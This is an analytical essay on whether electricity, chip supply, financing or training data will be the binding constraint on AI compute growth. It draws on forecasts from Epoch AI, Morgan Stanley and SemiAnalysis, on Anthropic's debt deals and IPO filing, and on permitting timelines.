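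Large gas turbines are sold out for years, as CSIS also reports, but other generators are available sooner. Xinhua reports that xAI has installed eight generators made from aircraft engines in Mississippi. An analyst at Rystad Energy says that a data center using such engines can open in two years.

A recent Morgan Stanley forecast offers the best quantitative evidence that power will bind first. The bank expects US data centers to need 97 GW by 2028 and to be 70 GW short, or 33 GW short after counting on-site gas, fuel cells and nuclear power. Wallstreetcn describes the shortfall as about a third of the power that Morgan Stanley's forecast of chip sales would require. Since 33 is 34% of 97, the 97 GW appears to be what those chips would draw. If so, the forecast implies that about a third of them will lack power. But on-site power already covers more than half of the 70 GW gap in this forecast,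 and developers still have time to add more before 2028.

The bank's analysts also warn that chipmakers are already producing more chips than there are places to put them. This claim is harder to reconcile with other evidence. AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in use, but that figure presumably includes half-built sites as well as idle chips. Large cloud companies usually buy servers only months before a site opens, so construction delays should first lead them to postpone chip orders, yet TSMC was still turning orders away in October 2026.

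Company statements add little evidence on whether power or chips will bind first. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs warning that the grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck. Anthropic's prospectus includes access to power as a business risk, but a prospectus lists nearly every risk a company could face.

### Paying more for electricity

Epoch AI's December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also for Epoch AI, gives a reason: energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for chips can probably pay for power.

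If electricity makes up a share e of the total cost and its price rises m-fold, the total cost rises by

e × (m − 1).

In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site, electricity is 7% of the yearly cost, so tripling its price would add 14% to the total. On Bernstein's figures, which have more expensive electricity and include no other costs except depreciation, tripling the price would add about a third.

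Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. He says that paying $3,500 per kilowatt for generating equipment instead of $1,500 would also add only a few cents an hour. That looks right. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so the extra $2,000 per kilowatt comes to $2,800 per chip, or about 6 cents an hour over five years. The hourly cost would be lower if the generators outlasted the chips.

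Even if buyers can afford expensive power, suppliers may not be able to provide it. EUV tools are also a tiny part of a data center's cost, yet Patel expects them to become the main bottleneck. He argues that power is different because there are many ways to generate it. Only three companies make large combined-cycle turbines, but SemiAnalysis tracks 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment. The cloud company Nebius is using ship engines at a data center for Microsoft in New Jersey. Patel expects several technologies to supply tens of gigawatts each by 2030, and hundreds of gigawatts together.

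So far, developers have ordered much more of this equipment than they are using. These technologies also all need electricians, and most need permits and gas pipelines. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint". At the peak, about 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene. At that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 people, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects developers to save labor by importing large prefabricated sections from Asia.

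The cost argument is right about demand, so a price rise is very unlikely to stop the buildout. Whether the power supply can grow fast enough depends on how much power developers need each year.

### Cutting demand at peak hours

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand peaks. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* cites a 2025 study by Norris and colleagues, which found that the existing US grid could supply 76 GW of new data centers if they cut back during those hours. Ostrovsky puts the cut at 0.25% of a data center's yearly energy use, which equals

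0.0025 × 8,760 hours ≈ 22 hours of full shutdown.

At the March 2026 rent of $10–13 billion a year, a one-gigawatt site earns $25–33 million in 22 hours and $5–6.5 billion in six months. Nearly any developer should therefore accept losing 22 hours of operation to open six months earlier.

Patel is more optimistic. He suggests that batteries and rarely used power plants could cover peak demand and free about 200 GW, or 20% of a roughly one-terawatt grid. But he concedes that the regulatory side is "not easy", and Ostrovsky notes that if cutting back at peak times were easy, data centers would already be doing it. The grid operator has to trust that a site will switch off when asked. The 76 GW is also a national total, and each site still needs a power line with enough spare capacity.

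Operators can move some AI work to another region more easily than they can stop it. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that a US government energy advisory board found that operators could send some users' requests to regions where the grid is less busy, but still saw a need for new dependable power supply.

Data centers therefore need power nearly all the time, which is less than the continuous supply assumed in the case for power. But once developers have connected 76 GW, they will have used up the spare capacity, and the next gigawatt will need new power plants.

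### Spreading one training run over several sites

A developer that cannot get 10 GW in one place could train a single model at many smaller sites. Epoch AI worked through an example with 23 sites near American gas plants, joined by 4,800 km of optical fiber. The training run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and last about 100 days.

Each site would hold a full copy of the model and process part of every batch of data. The sites would then combine their results, update the model and start the next batch. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion:

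2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million updates

100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

To keep the delay below 5%, the sites must exchange their results in about a quarter of a second. A signal takes 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the network. If each parameter takes 16 bits, sending all the results at 6 quadrillion bits a second takes another 0.19 seconds. The total is about 0.22 seconds, which is just fast enough. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings.

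Nobody has published a run like this. Nvidia has trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart, but Epoch AI's example has 200 times as many parameters and would span 23 sites. The additional links would lead to more failures, and the fiber would need permits in many states. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need more than about 10 GW.

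The example also depends on flexible demand. Its largest spare capacity is about 800 MW at Rock Springs in Maryland, a plant that generates only 2% of what it could because it runs mainly at peak times. A data center that used this power year-round would have to stop using it at those times. If each of the 23 sites shut down for 22 hours a year, all at different times, and the whole training run stopped each time, the run would lose about 6% of the year. Giving the other sites a larger share of each batch would avoid most of that loss.

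Training across sites means that a run is no longer limited by what one location can supply, and developers can use sites with less available power. The run still needs a total of 10 GW of electricity and about 3.7 million GPUs.

### The case for chips

Many companies make power equipment, but the chip supply chain depends on ASML, TSMC and three makers of high-bandwidth memory. ASML itself relies on specialized suppliers. The light source for its machines comes from San Diego and the optics come from Zeiss in Germany. In March 2026, Patel said that these suppliers had not tried to expand massively and that doing so would take a long time.

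Earlier shortages were easier to fix because packaging lines are quick to build and chipmakers could shift capacity from phones and PCs to AI. Little of that capacity will be left to shift by 2027, so growth has to come from new factories.

Suppliers respond slowly to higher prices and firm orders. Memory output has barely risen even though prices have soared, and Micron bought an old chip factory in Taiwan because building a new one takes two years. But ASML has considerably raised its plans for 2027 and 2028. The assumption that supply will expand slowly is therefore sound for 2026 and 2027 but weaker after that.

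Other foundries could help if the shortage is at TSMC. Intel and Samsung can already make advanced chips, and Elon Musk wants to build a factory that processes a million wafers a month. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two, but doubts he could quickly develop a manufacturing process. A new foundry would also need EUV tools, so it would add little once those run short. Patel thinks a simple replacement for EUV is very unlikely by 2030.

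Better chip designs get more computing from each wafer and each watt. Nvidia claims that its Rubin system delivers ten times Blackwell's performance per watt, according to S&P Global. SemiAnalysis' early tests imply about 1.9 times Blackwell's performance per watt and up to 2.9 times its performance per wafer. The gain per wafer is larger partly because each Rubin GPU draws more power, roughly twice as much as a Blackwell by S&P Global's account. The same number of wafers therefore needs more power with each generation. Better designs relieve the chip shortage more than the power shortage, which makes power more likely to bind next.

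### The forecasts in gigawatts a year

Some published forecasts cover the United States and others the world, and some give a total for 2030 while others give the amount added each year. Patel counts only the power that reaches the servers and says a whole site needs 20–30% more. To make the forecasts comparable, the last column of the table converts each one to gigawatts of computing equipment added per year, dividing whole-site figures by 1.25.

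One of the older forecasts comes from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which EPRI, the power industry's research institute, wrote with Epoch AI. According to Huq (2025), it put US AI power demand at 5 GW in 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030. Eleven months later, Ostrovsky wrote that demand could reach 100 GW.

Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 need about 30 GW, including power for cooling and other equipment. If compute grows 2.6-fold in 2026 and energy efficiency improves by 40%, the annual rate Epoch AI reports for leading AI chips, power use will grow 2.6 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.86-fold. That would add 26 GW of site capacity, of which about 21 GW would power computing equipment.

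| Forecast | Covers | As published | Computing equipment added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | US AI demand, 2025–30 | From 5 GW to over 50 GW | 7 GW |
| Ostrovsky | US AI demand to 2030 | Up to 100 GW in total | At least 11 GW |
| CSIS | US data centers that could open by 2030 | Over 80 GW | 13–16 GW |
| Morgan Stanley | US power available by 2028 | 64 GW | 13–17 GW |
| Morgan Stanley | US power needed by 2028 | 97 GW | 19–26 GW |
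| Patel | US capacity added in 2026 | About 20 GW | 20 GW |
| Epoch AI, extended at the trend | World chips in 2026 | 30 GW in total at the end of 2025 | 21 GW |
| Bernstein | World chips in 2026 | 35.5 GW | 28–36 GW |
| Patel, EUV limit | World chips in 2030 | 200 GW, or 140 GW with 70% of the tools | 140–200 GW |

Some rows involve guesses. The Ostrovsky row assumes that US capacity at the end of 2025 was no more than the world total of 30 GW. CSIS's 80 GW seems to include only computing equipment, because CSIS expects those sites to use 800 terawatt-hours a year, which is an average of 91 GW. Morgan Stanley's totals could cover either three or four years, and Bernstein's figure could be for servers alone or for whole sites.

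The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not fit in the table because it describes a single training run. Its estimate that American construction could support runs of around 10 GW is plausible on power alone. But a run that size would use a tenth of the US total that Ostrovsky projects, whereas frontier runs have recently used about 2.5% of the world's capacity. To do this, a company would have to concentrate much more of the country's computing on one model.

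### 2026 and 2027

The two estimates of world chip output in 2026 lead to opposite conclusions. If Epoch AI's trend holds, the new chips will need about 21 GW, which new American sites could almost supply by themselves, so chips would be the binding constraint. If Bernstein's figure is right, other countries would have to house 8–16 GW of the new chips, and some might sit idle until power is available.

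Epoch AI's estimate is more convincing because it is based on chip sales, and Bernstein's figure for 2025 looks too high by comparison. Sold-out memory and TSMC's full production lines also suggest that chips are scarcer than power worldwide. Chip supply will probably limit the world's total AI computing capacity through most of 2027, even though a shortage of power or finished buildings is holding back several large American companies.

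### 2028 to 2030

Patel expects EUV tools to be the limit by 2028 or 2029. If AI gets 70% of the tools, chipmakers could supply enough chips for 140 GW of computing equipment in 2030. Bernstein's figures imply that the United States is installing about half of the world's new AI equipment in 2026. If it keeps that share, it would have to add 70 GW of the 2030 total, 3.5 times as much as it is adding in 2026.

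Each gigawatt of computing would need 1.6–1.7 GW of generating capacity, because a site needs 20–30% more power than its servers, turbines run at about 90% of their rated output, and PJM wants a reserve of about 20%. That comes to 112–121 GW for the year. The three large turbine makers could together produce about 60 GW a year for all customers worldwide.

In the interview, Patel was asked whether power could keep up with 200 GW of chips a year. He answered that the various technologies would supply hundreds of gigawatts by the end of the decade, which is a total for several years. If that total is 300 GW over five years, that is 60 GW a year, enough for about 36 GW of computing. The grid's 76 GW of spare capacity would cover less than one year of additions at the 2030 rate.

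So Patel's forecast that chips will bind in 2028–30 holds only if each year's additions of power for American data centers are about 37% larger than the previous year's, or if developers build much more abroad. That is possible, but far from certain. Power is more likely than chips to bind unless new chip factories open late. Connection delays are the strongest argument that power will bind in this period, because a developer can get around them only by generating its own power or agreeing to cut back its use.

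### After 2030

*AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) calculates that AI capacity in the United States would reach 500 GW by 2035 if it grew from 50 GW in 2030 at the same pace as before. Running 500 GW all year would take about 4,400 terawatt-hours, more than the whole country used in 2023 (about 4,000). Spare off-peak capacity would hardly matter at that scale, and the country would be short of generation.

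Older power plants will also be closing. More than 130 GW of America's 188 GW of coal plants are at least 40 years old, and CSIS expects closures to speed up from the mid-2030s. It does not expect new reactor designs to supply much power before then.

Chips look less likely to prevent such growth. Adding 450 GW in five years means adding 90 GW a year, or about 72 GW of computing equipment. That is roughly half of what the world's EUV tools could support in 2030 if 30% of them were reserved for other products. Chipmakers would also have had several more years to build factories. If demand and funding last that long, electricity is more likely than chips to limit growth in the United States in the 2030s.

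## Whether money or data will run out before hardware

Chip factories and power plants limit how much AI compute companies can build, but a lack of money or data could make it not worth building that much. Investors pay for compute because they expect AI companies to earn the money back. If developers ran short of good training data, each additional chip would improve their models less and bring in less revenue. Investors would then supply less capital, so a shortage of data would look like a shortage of money.

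A modest fall in returns can greatly reduce the amount worth building. Suppose that compute C earns revenue of k × C^a, with a below 1 because each extra unit earns less than the one before, and that each unit costs p. Building more pays until the last unit earns only what it costs, which happens at

C = (a × k ÷ p)^(1/(1 − a)).

If a data shortage cuts k by 20%, the best amount of compute falls by 36% when a is 0.5 and by 67% when a is 0.8. If better models instead raise k by 20%, the best amount grows to about 2.5 times its original level when a is 0.8.

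### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips and buildings

*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article in The Information, estimates that meeting data center demand by 2030 could take almost $7 trillion. The cloud executives it quotes sound less worried. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave says that capital markets will always fund a project that has contracts with investment-grade customers. Charles Fisher of Lambda calls the difficulty "more of a choreography problem", because data centers take years to build and customers arrive much sooner.

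Anthropic is a harder test of whether AI companies can borrow, because it has no investment-grade credit rating. When it announced a $50 billion American buildout in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

About $34.5 billion of this debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. The borrower is a special purpose vehicle, a company set up for this one transaction. It buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the lease payments to repay its lenders. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the hardware that secures it.

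Five other companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build the data centers. Each will lease its site to the cloud company Fluidstack, which will supply the capacity to Anthropic.

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, tranche A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 point above Treasury yields | Broadcom |
| Chips, tranche A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| Chips, tranche B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None |
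| Lake Mariner data center | $3.2 billion | 7.75% | Google, in part |
| Four other data centers | $12.0 billion | Not given | Google, in part |

Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, guarantees up to $29 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders, who are owed $30 billion, would receive all of the sale money and another $10 billion from Broadcom, while the B lenders would get nothing.

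The B lenders' higher rate gives a rough idea of how risky they think Anthropic is. If they expect to lose everything in a default, 8.5% is worth the same on average as a safe 5.75% when the yearly chance of default, d, satisfies

(1 − d) × 1.085 = 1.0575,

which gives d ≈ 2.5%, or about 12% over five years. The real estimate could be lower, because lenders want extra pay for taking risks, or higher, if they expect to recover something from the racks.

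Google's guarantee covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At Lake Mariner, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf, in return. Lenders there still charge 7.75% interest, probably because construction could run late and the guarantee is limited.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term. Anthropic needed only a promise of future payments that lenders would accept, rather than $50 billion of its own.

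### How much depends on the guarantors

Much of that evidence concerns the creditworthiness of Broadcom and Google. Only the $4.5 billion B tranche, about 9% of the total, relied on Anthropic and the hardware alone.

Guarantees may not be able to cover much larger deals. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW for AI developers through 2028. On the terms of the first deal, Broadcom would have to guarantee up to $580 billion, minus whatever the developers had already repaid. The guarantees would also be least reliable if demand for AI collapsed, because Anthropic could default just as Broadcom's chip sales and the resale value of the racks were falling. 金融界's *黑石欲再筹360亿美元押注Anthropic* (2026) similarly argues that these deals move the risk of default from the AI developer to lenders, suppliers and guarantors rather than removing it. The same article reports a Citadel Securities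 forecast that debt for AI chips could pass $500 billion by 2028.

By October Anthropic was seeking another $60 billion for about 1.5 GW of TPUs. According to 金融界's *黑石被曝投资Anthropic次级债90亿美元，票息10%* (2026), the deal included $18 billion of junior debt, which carried 10% interest and would be repaid only after the senior debt. Blackstone's funds had committed to half of the junior debt. The junior debt in the first deal, four months earlier, had paid 8.5%. In June the rating agency KBRA had rated Anthropic BB+, the highest rating below investment grade, and many bond funds cannot buy debt with that rating (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026)).

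The higher rate shows that lenders are becoming more cautious, but not that they are running out of money. Anthropic was raising four times as much junior debt as before at a rate 1.5 percentage points higher, though the two deals are not perfectly comparable because its revenue had grown a great deal in between. Memory makers, by contrast, increased output by only 4% when prices rose 4.5-fold.

Higher interest rates also add little to the cost of chips. If a company repays a loan in equal yearly payments over five years, each $100 borrowed costs $23.60 a year at 5.75% and $26.40 a year at 10%, an increase of 12%. The increase is small because the loan is short, so most of each payment is principal. A 20-year loan for a building would cost 38% more a year at the higher rate. Expensive debt alone is therefore unlikely to stop chip purchases, unless lenders refuse to lend at any reasonable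 rate, as they sometimes do after a shock like the telecom bust.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's amended filing for its initial public offering (IPO), dated November 2, 2026, lists $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must keep paying for its compute even though its customers can leave at any time.

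The payments stretch out to 2045. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives the schedule:

| Due | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months from October 2026 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic can easily cover what falls due in the first 12 months. It had $131 billion on hand before its IPO and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The IPO raised $81 billion, of which about $79 billion went to the company, based on figures in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). The cash on hand and the IPO proceeds add up to about $210 billion, three times the amount due. At the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, selling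 another 5% of the company would raise $75 billion more.

Whether Anthropic can meet its commitments through 2030 depends on revenue. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. If revenue stayed at that rate, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. Together with the $210 billion, that makes $498 billion. Commitments of $447.5 billion would leave about $50 billion for four years of salaries and every other cost. Anthropic also expects to pay $150–175 billion under contracts with no fixed price, which are not included in the $895.4 billion. It therefore needs its revenue to grow, though far more slowly than it has been growing.

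Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Weaker demand could explain this, but so could a lack of compute to serve more customers, and the filing offers some support for the second explanation. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on short-term compute, which costs it significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. That is about half of its compute and infrastructure spending that quarter. Much of the $5.0 billion may have gone to SpaceX, whose contract costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

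A company short of money would not pay such a premium unless it expected to earn more from the compute. The short-term contracts contributed to an operating loss of $567 million, but so did a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. So compute was scarcer than money for Anthropic in the third quarter.

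Money could limit Anthropic's compute even if Anthropic has plenty of cash, because some of its suppliers are in a weaker position. About $213.8 billion of the commitments come from contracts that one side may be able to end, or that take effect only under certain conditions, such as the supplier obtaining financing. Anthropic warns that if suppliers cannot raise money at a reasonable cost, its capacity could arrive late, shrink or never arrive.

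### When two companies use most of the world's compute

Leading AI developers have been able to grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, then after t years it is

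20% × (4/3)^t.

It passes 40% after about two and a half years and reaches 84% after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. If Google, Meta and xAI grew quickly too, there would be less left to take and the limit would come sooner.

Once their share cannot rise much further, the two companies can keep quadrupling only if the world's stock quadruples as well, and the amount of new compute that the world buys must then quadruple every year. Epoch AI says this would require total capital expenditure on AI to more than double each year. That is cautious. If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, spending has to grow by

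4 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.9-fold a year.

From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.9 trillion in 2028, $8 trillion in 2029 and $23 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of the world's current economic output. If spending only doubled each year, it would still reach $8 trillion in 2030. Either path would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically.

The companies funding most of the buildout already spend most of their operating profits on AI, so they have little left to reinvest and are turning to outside investors. Radar Digital reports that Meta is seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale.

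Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the world's stock of compute tripled in one year and spending then stayed flat, with each dollar still buying 40% more compute every year. If owners kept their old chips, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year of flat spending, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, with growth slowly approaching 1.4-fold a year.

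Hardware would run short at the same time, because no one could build chip plants fast enough to make nearly three times as much equipment each year. A shortage of money could then be hard to tell apart from a shortage of factories, since investors would have to pay for the factories years before the factories sold anything.

### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of the largest training system. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s. Its Abilene site was due to have 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, making it about 160 times as powerful as the GPT-4 system. This is 3.55-fold growth a year, of which only about 1.4-fold comes from cheaper computing and the rest from larger budgets.

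Abilene's chips and buildings would cost $22–28 billion. On the same trend, the leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the first sum was borderline plausible and the second was not, unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If budgets stop growing, the computing power of new training systems grows only 1.4-fold a year. At the earlier pace, it would have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028:

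3.55⁶ ≈ 2,000.

Repeating that increase at 1.4-fold a year takes ln(2,000) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years, until about 2050.

Readers raised several objections. One expected chip designers' profit margins to shrink once buyers stopped increasing their budgets. Nesov answered that eliminating the avoidable margin, perhaps 60% of a system's cost, would save less than three years. Another reader estimated growth from the supply side, with chip production rising 1.3-fold a year and each chip's performance 1.2-fold. Together these give 1.56-fold growth a year, which shortens the wait to about 17 years. A third expected no visible slowdown in AI progress until 2031 or 2032, because developers take years to make full use of the compute they already have.

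Nesov's arithmetic still holds, but his assumption about commercial success looks less likely than it did in 2025. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has risen twelvefold in a year, and the company was seeking $60 billion for a single batch of chips. A $140 billion system in 2028 now looks affordable, but a $770 billion one in 2030 would still cost most of what the industry now spends on AI in a year.

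### How much data larger training runs need

Forecasts from before 2025, such as Epoch AI's 2024 data ceiling, depended heavily on how much text and video existed to train models on. These forecasts are now mostly of historical interest because developers have changed how much data their models need and where they get it.

Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, have increased the need for data. They take less compute than dense models to train to a given quality, but they need more data per active parameter to make the best use of their compute. Nesov cites measurements from January 2025 in which a model with one in eight parameters active needed about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and a model with one in 32 active needed about six times as many.

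Training takes roughly six operations per token for each active parameter. With N active parameters, D tokens and r tokens per active parameter, the compute is C = 6 × N × D and D = r × N. Combining the two gives

D = √(r × C ÷ 6).

Meta found that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, r, was 40 for its dense Llama 3 model. Starting from that figure, Nesov takes r to be 40 for a dense model, 120 for one that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, and 240 for one that uses a 32nd.

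| Training run | Dense | One in 8 active | One in 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, possible in 2026 | 160 trillion tokens | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, Nesov's estimate for 2028–29 | 580 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for 2030 | 1,150 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both from 2025, were trained on 36 and 40 trillion tokens, respectively. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, much of it low-quality. The sparsest model in the first row would therefore already need more unique text than is available.

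A developer with too little data can use a denser model, or train a larger model on fewer tokens. Both options use extra compute to make up for the missing data, so data and compute can partly replace each other. A data shortage would act like a rise in the price of compute, because developers would have to buy more compute to get the same result.

### Repeating data and making more

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text several times. A 2023 paper that Nesov cites found that training on a dataset about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much new text. Up to 15 passes still helped somewhat, and the gains ran out at around 60. Forty trillion tokens used five times count as 200 trillion, which is enough for the dense model of 2026 but only half of what the sparsest one needs. At 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the sparsest model would have to train on the same 40 trillion tokens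 70 times.

Those experiments used fewer than a trillion tokens. A reader of Nesov's essay suspected that repetition helps less with larger datasets, because they already contain the same ideas in many forms. Twenty explanations of one equation may teach a model little more than ten would. Another reader replied that large datasets keep helping because many facts are rare. A model may have to train on many more tokens to learn a fact that appears once in 100 billion.

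Quality can also matter more than novelty. In the same paper, training twice on the half of a dataset most similar to Wikipedia worked better than training once on the whole dataset. A developer running short of text should probably repeat the best text before adding worse text.

Developers can also have models write new training data. A model that writes more text mostly repeats what it has already learned, along with its mistakes. The text becomes more useful when something outside the model can check it. Suppose a model solves a difficult programming problem once in 100 attempts. A test program can identify the correct solution, and a new model trained on that solution learns to do something the old one rarely could.

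Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same kind of check directly. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This turns compute into training material, so the method needs far less human text. In 2025 Nesov doubted that the method taught models anything new. He cited a study that let models try each problem many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggests the training mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

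This also works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. A model learning to negotiate a contract or manage a project gets slower and less certain feedback. Cunningham and colleagues consider that AI may improve quickly at narrow tasks, such as optimizing its own code, but not at broader work that the economy values. Good data for that broader work could stay scarce even after developers have more checked mathematics and code than they can use.

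Better training methods can make the existing data go further. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the formula above implies that data needs grow by √5, or about 2.2-fold. Methods that each year got 2.2 times as much out of each token as the year before would make up for having no new data. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also cite research which found that most such progress comes from making data go further. If both findings hold for the largest models, the gains would be just enough, but GPT-2 was tiny by today's standards.

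### Whether pretraining still pays

The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large dataset. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that comes next, so a lower value means better prediction.

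GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 OpenAI models. The score fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence against a plateau, which seems clearly right for 2026. But in the earlier period, GPT-4 alone improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, more than three years' progress at the slower rate. So either pretraining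 nearly stalled after GPT-4, or OpenAI was mostly releasing smaller models that were cheaper to run.

More compute alone cannot explain the acceleration. Over a short range, the score falls by about the same amount each time training compute doubles. If compute had been doubling once a year, making the score fall 7.1 times as fast would take 7.1 doublings a year, or about 137-fold growth. OpenAI's total compute has recently been growing about fourfold a year, so most of the acceleration must have come from better methods, better data or a return to larger models. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), likewise attributes much of the recent speedup to more efficient use of compute.

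These scores show that a lack of data was not holding OpenAI back in 2026, but they do not show how much an extra dollar of compute would help, because OpenAI did not publish how much compute each model used. They also cover only the company's own code. Code is one of the easiest kinds of data to generate and check, so the scores might not reveal a shortage of other kinds.

They do make Nesov's doubts about reinforcement learning less important. Pachocki also thinks that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, reinforcement learning can keep producing better results as long as the underlying models keep improving. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68–0.70. At the 2026 pace, getting there from 0.76 would take roughly five months.

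Investors benefit only if customers pay for the better models. Demand for tokens has been growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, but capacity is short only for some kinds of work. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests at the end of 2025, but only 500 million for very long ones, such as an agent working through a large body of code. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Because there was plenty of capacity for short requests, the return on more compute depends mainly on long tasks. Many of these are programming tasks, for which checked data is easiest to make, so a shortage of data is unlikely to hold back spending on compute before 2028.

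## How permitting and energy policy move the constraint

Electricity is likely to overtake chips as the limit on American AI around 2028, partly because approvals are slow. Governments can speed up approvals sooner than turbine makers can build factories, but governments can also make approvals slower.

### Approvals, factories and construction

Getting approval to connect a new American power plant to the grid typically takes longer than everything after that. In 2023, the median wait was 55 months, of which getting a signed connection agreement took about 34, according to Works in Progress. That leaves roughly 21 months for construction, though the split is approximate because the two medians cover different groups of plants.

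Other approvals that developers generally need before construction are also slow. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) reports that federal environmental reviews and local zoning can each take years, and that new transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005.

Equipment and construction cause the remaining delays. American-made transformers and circuit breakers take about three years to arrive, and Anthropic expects a gigawatt data center to take up to two years to build. A gas plant can take as little as a year to build, according to CSIS, but only once its turbines arrive. Loans or guaranteed orders could persuade manufacturers to expand, but the expansion would take years.

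A faster approval helps only if it was the step holding up the project. Suppose a data center needs a building, a grid connection and a new power plant, and the developer works on all three at once. These illustrative figures are in months:

| Change (cumulative) | Permits and building | Grid studies and upgrades | Power plant | Site opens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 + 24 = 42 | 24 + 21 = 45 | 48 | 48 |
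| Grid studies take half as long | 42 | 12 + 21 = 33 | 48 | 48 |
| Developer uses faster generators | 42 | 33 | 24 | 42 |
| Permits take 6 months | 6 + 24 = 30 | 33 | 24 | 33 |

Halving the duration of the grid studies saves no time at first, because the site still has to wait for its power plant. All three changes together save 15 months.

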